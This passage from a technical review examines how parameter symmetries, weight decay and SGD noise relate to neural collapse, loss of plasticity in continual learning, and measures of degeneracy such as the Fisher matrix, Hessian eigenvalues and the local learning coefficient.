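*Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports a direct test with syre, again on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. At a weight decay coefficient of 0.0005, the features had low rank with and without syre, although syre narrowed the gaps between their eigenvalues. At ten times that decay, syre largely suppressed the low-rank structure. Low-rank features therefore do not require permutation symmetry at an ordinary level of decay.

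A simpler model predicts both the rank and the angles. The unconstrained features model treats the last-layer features H as free parameters, as if the earlier layers could produce any features at all. With squared error, a classifier matrix W and a bias b, the loss is

½‖WH + b − Y‖² + γ(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²),

where the columns of Y are the labels. The result for products of two matrices then applies, and weight decay lowers each singular value of the centred labels by 2γ. With C classes of n images each, the centred labels have C − 1 singular values, all equal to √n. They all shrink by the same amount, so the solution keeps the geometry of the labels. Images of the same class get identical features, and every pair of classes gets the same angle, with cosine −1/(C − 1).

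This model has a symmetry, since rotating H and W together leaves the loss unchanged. This symmetry lets weight decay remove unused directions, while the labels determine which directions remain and how they are arranged. But rotating the features is not generally an exact symmetry in real ReLU networks, so the model does not support the claim that permutation symmetry causes neural collapse.

It also suggests why syre had little effect at ordinary decay. A small offset hardly changes the directions that encode the labels. Stronger decay shrinks those directions but not the offset, so random directions make up more of what is left.

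Regression tests the prediction about rank more sharply, because the targets can have unequal singular values. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) trained a network to predict four running times of the same computation, which are so correlated that they span about one dimension. The features in the later layers also collapsed to about one dimension. With ten targets that depended on two underlying quantities, the features collapsed to about two dimensions. Permutation symmetry alone does not predict how many dimensions remain in either case.

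Collapse required weight decay in these tests. A ResNet-18 that predicted speed and steering from driving images collapsed at a decay coefficient of 0.005. At 0.0005 and below, it did not collapse, even though its training and test losses were low.

The unconstrained features model also has limits. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) notes that most results about it describe global minima, not how gradient descent reaches them. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) extended the results about global minima to modern architectures in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. But Rangamani and Unal point out that in plain networks with many layers and more than two classes, solutions of even lower rank can have a lower regularized loss than neural collapse.

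Depth can favour low rank without weight decay. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied a deep linear version of the model with cross-entropy loss and no regularization. They found that low-rank matrices retain more of their norm when multiplied together. For example, the product of four identical diagonal matrices, each with norm 1, has norm 1 if each matrix has one nonzero entry, but only 1/27 if each has nine equal nonzero entries. Training therefore tends toward low-rank alternatives to neural collapse, although wider networks with random initial weights tend toward higher rank.

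This is consistent with the regression tests, which needed weight decay. With squared error and no decay, training can stop at any of the many weight settings that fit the targets. A network trained with cross-entropy can still lower its loss by increasing its weights after it classifies every image correctly, so depth continues to influence which solution it approaches.

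## Networks retrained on new tasks as a test of trapping

A network that has fallen into a symmetric subspace may still solve its task well, since many tasks need only a fraction of its units. Its performance should suffer when it is retrained on a task that needs the lost units. The symmetry comes from the network and holds for any data, so SGD cannot leave the subspace on the new task either.

Researchers call this kind of failure loss of plasticity, meaning that after some training, a network learns new material less well than a freshly initialized network of the same design. Catastrophic forgetting is a different problem, in which a network loses what it had already learned. Networks that lose plasticity often also have larger weights, more inactive units and lower-rank features, so symmetry is only one of several possible explanations.

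### Ten regressions in a row

Ziyin trained linear models on ten regression tasks in sequence, each with 100 inputs and 100 examples. One model learned its coefficients directly, and another represented each coefficient as a product of two weights. Training used Adam without momentum for 25,000 steps per task. The number of dead parameters, those whose gradient had vanished, stayed minimal in the direct model but rose steadily from task to task in the product model. Adding random noise with variance 0.0001 to every gradient brought the number back down to the direct model's level, as did adding a small fixed random offset to every weight.

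The symmetry clearly matters here, but the experiment hardly tests plasticity. All ten datasets came from the same distribution, with the same true coefficients, so no task required learning anything new. Ziyin also counted dead parameters and did not report prediction error. Noise lowers that count almost automatically, because it keeps both weights of a pair away from zero whether or not their product approaches the right value. The noise is also not weak under Adam, because once a weight's own gradient has vanished, Adam divides the noise by its typical size and takes steps of the usual length.

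Ziyin does not mention using weight decay in the experiment. Without it, a fixed offset only shifts the starting point, so the success of the offsets would be puzzling.

### Scrambled digits and a slippery floor

Ziyin and colleagues ran more realistic tests with syre, which centres weight decay on a fixed random point instead of zero. They trained a small convolutional network on the original MNIST digits and then on nine versions with scrambled pixels, using SGD and a weight decay of 0.01. Under ordinary decay, the network's rank gradually fell and its test accuracy fell too. With syre, the rank stayed close to full and the accuracy held steady.

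The second test was Slippery-Ant, in which a simulated walking robot must adapt to friction that changes every five million steps. The robot learned with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Under plain PPO, the control network's effective rank and the robot's return (its total reward) both fell quickly. With syre and a weight decay of 0.002, neither fell, and both stayed above the levels reached with ordinary weight decay of the same strength. The results are averages over five runs.

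These results are better evidence that syre preserves plasticity than that symmetry destroys it. Plain PPO lost rank even though it used no weight decay, so decay cannot explain that decline, although gradient noise might. Syre can also revive dead ReLU units by pulling their weights toward random offsets, where they may respond to some inputs again. Counting the revived units would show how much of the benefit comes from this.

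### Clones whose weights differ

Joudaki and colleagues tested trapping directly by starting networks in a symmetric state. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, doubled its width by giving every unit a copy, and trained the larger network for another 500 epochs. Under both SGD and Adam, the units and their copies stayed matched, and the larger network could still represent only what the smaller one could.

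They also proved that units can be trapped as clones without having identical weights. This happens if the units of each layer can be divided into blocks so that, for any two connected blocks, every receiving unit gets the same total weight from the sending block and every sending unit sends the same total to the receiving block. Units within a block then have equal activations and equal error signals, so every connection between two blocks gets the same gradient. The weights of these connections all change by the same amount, which keeps the totals equal.

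For example, the nine weights between two blocks of three units could form a magic square:

| | To unit 1 | To unit 2 | To unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From unit 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| From unit 2 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| From unit 3 | 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row and column adds up to 15. If the sending units are clones, so are the receiving units, even though any swap of units changes these nine weights. The distance d that Chen and colleagues used to count identical units would not detect this, because d is 0.46 for the incoming weights of the first two receiving units, far above the cutoff of 0.1. Counts based on weights can therefore understate how many units are redundant.

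The proof covers fully connected and convolutional layers, residual connections, normalization layers and attention heads, as long as connected layers group their units into matching blocks. It holds for SGD, RMSProp and Adam under the same conditions as for identical units. Weight decay that shrinks every weight by the same factor does not release the clones, although Joudaki and colleagues name weight decay as an exception. Such decay keeps equal totals equal and only erases the differences between the clones' weights.

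Noise that acts separately on each weight does release clones, and so does dropout. In fully connected networks, a single step with noise of relative size 0.01 was enough to start an escape. Relative size 0.01 here means that each weight receives noise equal to 1% of the norm of the whole gradient, so with 10,000 weights the total noise is as large as the gradient itself. Vision transformers also left the trap after a small perturbation but did not move far from it. Normalization alone did not separate existing clones.

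To see whether such states arise naturally, Joudaki and colleagues trained four types of network on 40 successive tasks, each with five classes from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. The share of dead or duplicate units rose as training accuracy fell. They trained without weight decay, so decay cannot have produced the duplicates. But they identified duplicates by similar activations, and units can respond alike without being trapped. In another experiment, a network trained with SGD on a slowly changing regression task steadily lost rank. Switching to continual backpropagation, which reinitializes the least useful units, restored the rank and lowered the loss. Reinitialization would help with frozen units as well as cloned ones.

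### Steps that are too large

In *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025) explain a related failure without appealing to trapping. In this failure, called loss of trainability, a network stops making progress even on its training data. They trained a two-layer network with 256 units per hidden layer to memorize new random labels for MNIST images in each of 40 tasks.

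No single symptom predicted failure. With an L2 penalty, the Hessian kept a high rank while accuracy fell to about 0.1, no better than guessing. A different penalty, which limits drift in the weights, gave a similar rank but an accuracy of about 0.65. Two networks whose weights grew by similar amounts also performed differently.

Their explanation starts from the average effect of one step. If K is the largest curvature and v the variance of the single-example gradients, a step of size α is certain to lower the expected loss when

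α < (2/K) · ‖∇L‖² / (‖∇L‖² + v/B).

With ‖∇L‖² = 0.01, v = 1 and a batch size of 16, the step-size limit is about a seventh of its noise-free value. Baveja and colleagues add a second limit, which tightens when the curvature fluctuates. With Adam, the effective step size gradually rose over successive tasks and increasingly exceeded these limits. A scheduler that kept each layer's steps below a combined limit improved accuracy with all three training methods they tried.

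No learning rate can free a network from an exact invariant set, so if smaller steps alone rescued a network, it was not exactly trapped. But the scheduler ran from the beginning, and smaller steps also weaken the attraction caused by gradient noise, so the scheduler may have prevented collapse rather than reversed it. Switching it on only after a network had failed would distinguish between the two.

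### Two ReLU units that are almost parallel

Ordinary training brings units close together without making them exactly equal. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, analysed how such units separate again. Their network has two ReLU units and no biases,

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁·x) + a₂ ReLU(w₂·x),

with inputs spread evenly over a disk of radius 2. On the first task, the label is ReLU(x₁), where x₁ is the first coordinate, and one unit is enough to compute it. On the second, the label is ‖x‖, which rewards units that point in opposite directions. If one unit's weights are a positive multiple of the other's, half the mean squared error is at least 0.59. With opposite units it falls to about 0.19, so an error of 0.4 or less proves that the units have separated.

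Let λ = 2γ be the rate at which weight decay alone shrinks a weight, and let time be the number of steps multiplied by η. The numbers below use λ = 0.05. The first task turns both units toward the same direction, and weight decay then shrinks the angle δ between them roughly as e^(−λT), where T is the time spent on that task. Without decay, the angle would shrink only as 1/T.

Each unit is active on half of the disk. At angle δ, the two units are active on the same inputs except in two thin wedges, which contain a fraction δ/π of all inputs. When both units are active and the network's error is e, a step with a batch size of one changes each of them by the same rule:

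a → (1 − ηλ)a − ηe(w·x), w → (1 − ηλ)w − ηe·a·x.

This rule multiplies the weights of both units by the same matrix, so parallel units stay parallel. On the second task, it shrinks the separation between nearly parallel units on average at the rate λ. An input from the wedges activates only one of the two units, so it can push them apart by an amount of order η/B, however small δ is.

Gradient flow follows the average over all inputs. Since the pushes have probability δ/π, they make the angle grow in proportion to itself, at a rate of 2/π ≈ 0.64. Subtracting λ leaves a net rate of 0.59, so recovery takes λT/(2/π − λ), or about 0.085T, plus a constant.

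SGD gets the push only if a minibatch happens to include an input from the wedges. Until then the angle keeps shrinking and such inputs become rarer. Adding up the chances over all future minibatches gives an expected number of

Bδ/(πλη) = Γ/(πλ), where Γ = Bδ/η.

Zhao and colleagues call Γ the disagreement budget. If every such input led to recovery, the probability of ever recovering would be 1 − e^(−Γ/(πλ)).

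In one run, T was 400, η was 0.001 and the batch size was 16. The first task left an angle of 1.67 × 10⁻⁸, so Γ was 0.00027. All future minibatches together would contain 0.0017 wedge inputs on average, so only about one run in 590 would ever draw one. Gradient descent on the expected loss recovered by time 34. SGD would need a batch size of about 9,400 to draw one wedge input on average.

The next table shows simulations that started at chosen angles, with η = 0.01 and 128 runs per row.

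| Batch size | Starting angle δ | Budget Γ | Expected wedge inputs | Predicted recovery | Recovery by time 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.016 | 0.10 | 10% | 8% |
| 64 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.064 | 0.41 | 34% | 25% |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 0.64 | 47% | 34% |
| 16 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.16 | 1.02 | 64% | 63% |
| 64 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.64 | 4.07 | 98% | 98% |

No run recovered after time 112, so training for longer did not help.

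The theorem shows that once the length of the first task, T, exceeds a multiple of log(B/η), SGD with a small enough learning rate η stays stuck with high probability for a time of order e^(c/η), where c is a constant. A network that skips the first task learns the second quickly. The proof covers a set of starting weights, and a standard normal initialization falls in this set just over 1% of the time. For any fixed T, SGD recovers if η is small enough, so the failure requires a first task that is long relative to log(1/η).

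Zhao and colleagues also trained from 64 random starting points in the region their theory covers. By time 200 on the second task, SGD had recovered in all 64 runs after T = 100, in 59 after T = 200, in 20 after T = 300 and in 7 after T = 400. Gradient descent always recovered. When they cut the learning rate by a factor of 16, the value of T at which half the runs failed rose by 53, from 242 to 295. The logarithmic rule predicts a rise of 55.

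### Why this is not attraction by noise

In the smooth theory, gradient noise pulls units together because the transverse curvature varies between minibatches, and this pull fades as the learning rate falls. In the two-unit model, weight decay brings the units together. They then stay together under SGD because its minibatches miss the few inputs that would separate them.

The smooth criterion also gives contradictory results depending on how it is calculated. For almost every individual input, the curvature at exactly parallel units does not include the effect of the wedges, so averaging over inputs gives shrinkage at the rate λ for any learning rate. The curvature of the average loss gives growth at the rate 0.59. The two calculations agree for smooth losses, but here the edges of the wedges move with the weights, so swapping averaging and differentiation changes the result. Neither calculation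 includes the starting angle, which decides the outcome.

Varying the batch size or learning rate would not easily distinguish the two mechanisms, since larger batches and smaller steps help units separate under both. Removing weight decay is more informative. With a starting angle of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, recovery levelled off at 4% with weight decay λ = 0.05 and at 29% with λ = 0.01. Without decay on the second task, recovery kept rising and reached 98% by time 1,000.

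Another control added tiny random noise to the weights after each step. When each unit received its own noise, recovery rose from 4% to 23%, 89% and 100% as the noise scale increased from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵. When both units received the same noise, recovery was only 4%, 5% and 10% at these scales. The noise therefore helps mainly by making the units different, as in the cloning experiments.

### From two units to real networks

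In a wider network, other units may fit the new task, so a parallel pair need not prevent learning. The fraction δ/π holds for inputs of any dimension if the units have no biases and the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. For smooth activation functions such as GELU, the wedge becomes a gradual transition, a case Zhao and colleagues do not resolve. Their proof also assumes plain SGD and freshly drawn inputs. On a finite dataset, the trap could be harder to escape, because once no training example lies in the wedges, even full-batch gradient descent gets no push out of it.

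The training times are plausible. With a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 128 and γ = 0.00025, log(B/η)/λ is about 14,300, which corresponds to 143,000 steps. Momentum of 0.9 would reduce this to roughly 10,000 steps. These estimates are rough at best, because the calculation ignores the theorem's constants and assumes that two units have become redundant in the same way as in the model.

The effect of weight decay is the clearest way to tell the competing explanations apart. Decay should help if growing weights cause the loss of plasticity, but make it worse if near-parallel units are the cause. Zhao and colleagues note that decay toward zero preserves plasticity in other settings, which suggests that growing weights matter there. Yet Baveja and colleagues' network failed with an L2 penalty, so controlling the size of the weights is not always enough. Inactive units are another cause,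 and they can stay inactive without resembling other units.

The shared-noise control could help separate these causes in a large network that has lost plasticity. An experimenter would find pairs of nearly parallel units and add either the same noise to both units in a pair or independent noise of equal size to each. Both treatments disturb inactive units and change weight norms to a similar degree, but only independent noise directly pushes the paired units apart. If independent noise restored learning much better than shared noise did, nearly parallel units would be a major cause of the lost plasticity.

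## What symmetric solutions do to measures of degeneracy

A network in a symmetric subspace behaves like a smaller network, so its parameter count overstates what it can do. Several measures are meant to correct for this by detecting degeneracy, meaning weight directions along which the loss changes more slowly than quadratically or not at all. These measures often give conflicting results at symmetric solutions. For example, a dead unit can lower one by a factor of a hundred and leave another unchanged. It also matters whether the unit died because the task didn't require it or because noise or weight decay suppressed it.

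### Gradients, curvature and parameter count

The Fisher matrix F averages products of gradient components over the data, with labels drawn from the network's own predictions. Along a direction n it gives the mean squared slope of the loss,

nᵀFn = E[(n·∇ℓ)²].

On a symmetric subspace, no example's gradient has a transverse component. As Ziyin points out, F is therefore zero in every transverse direction, however well the network fits the data.

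The Hessian can be nonzero there, because its transverse block depends on the remaining errors and can have either sign. The product of two weights, with loss ½(uw − 1)² and decay γ(u² + w²), shows the difference. In *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026) calculated its curvatures with and without the penalty. Each cell below gives the value along (1, 1), then along (1, −1), at the minimum of the penalized loss.

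| Decay γ | Minimum | Fisher matrix | Hessian of training loss | Hessian with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | u = w = 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 0.2 | u = w ≈ 0.77 | 1.2, 0 | 0.8, 0.4 | 1.2, 0.8 |
| 0.6 | u = w = 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 0.2, 2.2 |

Without weight decay, all three matrices have one zero eigenvalue, which comes from the rescaling symmetry. At γ = 0.2, only the Fisher matrix still has it. At γ = 0.6, the unit is dead and the Fisher matrix is zero, but the penalized Hessian has two positive eigenvalues, as if both weights were in use.

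A simple parameter count does not require measuring curvature. Ziyin and colleagues proved that if a network with d parameters starts in a symmetric subspace, then at every later step some model with d − rank(P) parameters could compute the same function. Two identical units with 201 weights each therefore count as 201 weights instead of 402. This count is only an upper limit, because the remaining weights may be redundant in other ways.

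### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, measures degeneracy by volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to individual trained networks. Take a local minimum of the expected loss and a small ball around it, and let V(ε) be the volume of weights in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks,

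V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

apart from possible factors of log ε. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. If the loss is quadratic in all d directions, the region is an ellipsoid whose widths are proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2. Degeneracy makes the volume shrink more slowly and lowers λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) accordingly treats 2λ as an effective dimension.

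In Bayesian learning from n examples, λ/n also gives the expected excess test loss when n is large. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cautions that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and does not apply directly to SGD.

A linear unit with d inputs is enough to show what collapse does to λ. Let the unit compute u(w·x) and the target be v·x. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the expected loss is ½‖uw − v‖² plus a constant.

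If v is not zero, the solutions form a curve on which uw = v. The loss is quadratic in the d directions across this curve, so λ = d/2. If v is zero, the loss is ½u²‖w‖². For a given w near the origin, the loss is at most ε when |u| ≤ √(2ε)/‖w‖. Integrating this range of u over w gives a volume proportional to √ε when d is at least 2, so λ = ½. With 100 inputs, λ is 50 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Aoyagi's general formula for linear networks, which Lau and colleagues reproduce, gives the same values.

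The table compares the measures for all the kinds of solution with d = 100.

| Solution | Parameters left by the reflection | Fisher rank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| v ≠ 0, uw = v | 101 | 100 | 50 |
| v = 0, w = 0, u ≠ 0 | 101 | 100 | 50 |
| v = 0, u = 0, w ≠ 0 | 101 | 1 | 0.5 |
| v = 0, u = 0, w = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the last row lies in the symmetric subspace, but a unit whose output weight alone is zero has the same λ. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that the λ of a region equals the smallest λ of any point in it. Points with u = 0 and w ≠ 0 lie arbitrarily close to the origin, so the origin cannot have a higher λ than those points. Collapse can still change λ without changing the function. If w is already zero, weight decay shrinks u, and λ falls from 50 to 0.5 when the unit reaches the origin.

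### Why the rescaling orbit does not explain the drop

This drop occurs because the loss u²‖w‖² is of fourth order at the origin. The rescaling symmetry does not cause it, since rescaling leaves the weights at the origin unchanged. Their orbit is a single point and contributes no flat direction. When v is not zero, the loss is constant along the curve of rescaled solutions, so only 100 of the 101 directions count toward λ, which is 50 instead of 50.5.

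*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) proposed a way to tell the two cases apart in a trained network. The method moves the weights a distance t along a suspected dead direction and tracks the Fisher matrix's value in that direction. Along an orbit, the value stays near zero. If a unit's input and output weights both start at zero and grow with t, the unit's output grows as tᵏ and the Fisher value as t^(2k−2), where k is 2 for ReLU and GELU and 3 for squared ReLU. In small vision transformers trained from scratch, Shirodkar measured k as 3.00 for squared ReLU and about 2.0 for GELU. A fine-tuned DINOv2 vision transformer had no dead units to measure.

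The order k gives a coefficient of 1/(2k) for one direction, but one direction is not enough to determine λ. For the linear unit, k = 2 gives ¼, whereas the correct value is ½. They differ because the loss stays at zero when only u or only w changes.

Duplicate units also create degenerate directions. Raising one copy's output weights and lowering the other's by the same amount leaves the function unchanged. Moving their input weights by t in opposite directions changes the output by order t². If the network fits the data exactly, the loss then grows as t⁴. If errors remain, the loss can instead grow as t², as it does at the local minima that Fukumizu and Amari found on lines of parameters formed by splitting one unit into two. Those directions then count fully toward λ even though the Fisher matrix is zero along them, so half the Fisher rank is not a safe substitute for λ.

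### When the data still call for the unit

The definition of λ assumes a local minimum. If v is not zero but noise or weight decay still holds the unit at zero, the origin is a saddle point of the training loss. In a small ball around it, about half of the weight settings have a lower loss than the origin, so V(ε) does not shrink to zero with ε and there is no useful exponent.

Software will still return a number. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained ones and computing

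(n / log n) × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network).

Lau and colleagues' sampler follows minibatch gradients and adds random noise of the same scale to every weight. A penalty (κ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² keeps the samples near the trained weights θ*. Unlike SGD's noise, the added noise pushes weights off a symmetric subspace. If the sampler then finds lower losses, the estimate can be negative, which they list as a known failure when θ* is not at a minimum.

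A less obvious failure is a plausible positive number. For the linear unit, one can calculate what an ideal sampler would return at the origin. Take 100 inputs, 50,000 examples and label noise of variance 1:

- With v = 0, the estimate is 0.5, which is correct.
- With a v of length 0.1, it is about 0.09.
- With a v of length 0.2, it is about −42.

The learned solution has λ = 50 in both of the last two cases. In the second case, the sampler mostly stays near u = 0 because many more weight settings lie there than near uw = v. The unit then looks like a harmless dead unit, although the network needs it to fit the data. These values barely change for κ between 1 and 10, the range that Lau and colleagues recommend for difficult cases. In a large network, even a contribution of −42 could go unnoticed in a total of several thousand.

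The sampler can also move between solutions of equal loss. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that sampling of this kind pulls the weights toward more degenerate parts of a solution set. A chain that starts at w = 0 and u ≠ 0, where λ is 50, may therefore drift toward u = 0 and give an estimate near 0.5.

### Including weight decay in the measured loss

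If decay holds the unit at zero, adding γ(u² + ‖w‖²) to the loss removes the saddle, but it also removes the degeneracy. A dead unit then has positive curvature in all 101 directions, so λ = 50.5. A working unit also has λ = 50.5, because decay adds curvature along the rescaling orbit. The one exception is at the collapse threshold, γ = ‖v‖/2, where the loss is fourth-order in one direction and λ = 50.25.

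Estimates from finite data fall between these limits. For a dead unit with v = 0, the same 50,000 examples and γ = 0.00025, the ideal estimate is 0.5 when the measured loss leaves out decay. When the loss includes decay, the estimate is about 35 with κ = 1 and about 10 with κ = 10, so most of it reflects the penalty and the sampler's settings.

In the Bayesian theory, a fixed prior that favours small weights does not affect λ, since the data outweigh it as n grows. The data do not outweigh a decay term in the average loss in this way, because its total strength also grows with n.

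Including weight decay in the loss does not help when gradient noise holds the unit at zero and decay alone would be too weak to do so, because the origin is then a saddle of the penalized loss as well. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) describes another case. A network that is trained from small initial weights and ends up with units at zero is usually at a saddle of the penalized loss, because those units allow small changes that lower the weight norm without changing the error.

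### How measured coefficients vary with training settings

Lau and colleagues estimated coefficients for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with five runs per setting. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024 and the momentum from 0 to 0.9. The estimates fell with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum, while test accuracy rose. Most networks reached a training loss near zero, so differences in training loss do not obviously explain the pattern.

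Collapse by gradient noise would produce these trends, but so would a tendency of noisy training to find flatter minima. For the learning-rate runs, the sampler took 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷, so its added noise moves even a perfectly flat weight by a standard deviation of only about 0.024. By this calculation, a direction with curvature 0.01 adds about 0.013 to the estimate, and one with curvature 0.001 adds a tenth of that, although each contributes 0.5 to the exact coefficient. The estimates therefore depend heavily on ordinary curvature, and a flatter network gets a lower estimate even if no unit has collapsed.

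The batch-size result also calls for caution because Chen and colleagues found no consistent trend with batch size when they counted independent units in image classifiers. The training settings differed, so the findings don't contradict each other, but these counts don't support reading a lower coefficient as fewer distinct units. Lau and colleagues also removed runs with negative estimates or diverging samplers. These were rare, but one would expect units held at saddles to produce negative estimates.

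In a separate experiment, stronger weight decay also lowered the estimates. The networks were trained with decay coefficients γ of up to 0.1, but the sampler used the loss without the penalty. Decay pulls ordinary weights away from the minimum of that loss, which biases the estimate downward. For example, a single weight with a best value of 0.1 and a curvature of 1 has a learning coefficient of 0.5 at any decay strength. With 50,000 examples, however, an ideal sampler would return 0.49 for γ = 0.01 and −0.14 for γ = 0.1. This mismatch, as well as real degeneracy, may therefore have contributed to the measured decline.

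Shirodkar compared coefficients estimated by sampling with counts of dead units in transformers trained on arithmetic. The comparison excluded seven of the 18 checkpoints because their estimates were negative or had not converged. Among the other 11, a measure based on the number of dead units had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the estimated coefficient, so checkpoints with more dead units tended to have lower coefficients. But this correlation mainly reflected differences between optimizers, and within a single run the two measures moved in opposite directions. The sampler gave a negative estimate when applied to a single dead unit, and no setting passed the convergence checks.

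The coefficient depended strongly on the optimizer. In a one-block transformer that learned addition modulo 113, the median coefficient of the feed-forward block was 756 with SGD, 23 with AdamW and 17 with Muon, so the SGD network, which was trained without weight decay, was the least degenerate. Validation accuracy was at least 98% throughout. One variant of Adam gave 0.4 because the normalization layer before the block had shrunk its scale to almost zero. The block therefore received a constant input, and its individual units had not necessarily collapsed.

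### Negative and near-zero Hessian eigenvalues

Between 2016 and 2019, groups led by Sagun, Ghorbani and Alain found many small negative Hessian eigenvalues in trained networks. Ziyin cites these results as a hint that training converges to saddle points, which the theory of collapse predicts.

Weight decay can also explain negative eigenvalues in the Hessian of the training loss. Moving along a rotation orbit changes neither the training loss nor the norm of the weights, so at a stationary point of the penalized loss, that loss has zero curvature along the orbit. Since the penalty adds 2γ to the curvature in every direction, the training loss alone must have curvature −2γ there. Ersoy and colleagues counted these directions for linear networks with one hidden layer. With 100 hidden units and five learned directions, their formula gives 485 negative eigenvalues at a minimum of the penalized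 loss.

A more specific test is to check whether the training-loss Hessian has an eigenvalue below −2γ, which is impossible at a minimum of the penalized loss. If it does, either the network is at a saddle, where gradient noise may be holding it, or training has not finished. The test requires an L2 penalty, so it does not apply to AdamW.

Near-zero eigenvalues are even weaker evidence of collapse. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, argue that most of them come from continuous symmetries that a nonlinearity breaks only slightly. In a two-layer linear network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and three outputs, the output layer can undo any invertible transformation of the hidden layer, which produces 400 zero eigenvalues and leaves 60 nonzero ones. When they gradually changed the activation from linear to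 ReLU, 20 of the 400 stayed at zero because ReLU units can still be rescaled. Nearly all the rest of the 400 grew as the square of the nonlinearity's strength but stayed small.

They found a similar pattern in a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 to 53% test accuracy. After they equalized the variance of the 100 main input directions, a linear version of the network predicted 900 directions of high curvature. Apart from nine outliers, the 900 leading Hessian eigenvectors had almost no overlap with the directions predicted to be flat, whereas a random vector would have an overlap of 0.998. The first 5,000 eigenvectors covered about 95% of the predicted high-curvature directions, so nearly all of the remaining 400,000 or so eigenvectors lie along approximate symmetries or input directions with little variance. A network can have this many almost flat directions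 without any dead or duplicate units.

Conversely, a dead unit may add no zeros. Suppose one of the 20 hidden units in the linear example dies and the other 19 still fit the target. All 23 of the dead unit's weights have zero Fisher value, but the remaining 19-unit network has 23 fewer flat directions than the original. The Fisher rank is still 60 and λ is still 30. The large drop in the single-unit example occurs because no other unit can respond to the same inputs.

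### Simplifying a network before measuring it

It therefore makes sense to remove redundant units before measuring degeneracy. One can merge two exact copies into a single unit whose output weights are the sum of theirs, and delete any unit whose output weights are zero. If only a unit's input weights are zero, its output is constant, so one can add its contribution to the next layer's bias and delete the unit. When query and key matrices have lost the same direction, one can rotate both and delete a column from each. For near-copies or nearly dead units, these changes preserve the network's function only approximately, so the loss needs checking before and after.

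Removing exactly symmetric units also removes the transverse directions and any saddle they caused. The smaller network can then be at a proper local minimum, where λ has its usual meaning, even if the original was not. But λ then describes only the smaller network, and doesn't show whether a deleted unit would still help with the task. To check that, one can measure the curvature in the deleted directions, or add the unit back with small random weights and continue training at a lower learning rate.

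The same preparation helps when decomposing a network into parts, since a method that treats each unit as a separate part may count a feature twice if two duplicate units share it.

Any published estimate should come with the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, number of steps, and the strength and form of weight decay, since the SGD and AdamW networks above differed by a factor of 33 on the same task. For a sampled coefficient, readers also need to know the number of examples, the sampler's step size and chain length, the value of κ, whether the measured loss included decay, and how many negative estimates the researchers discarded.
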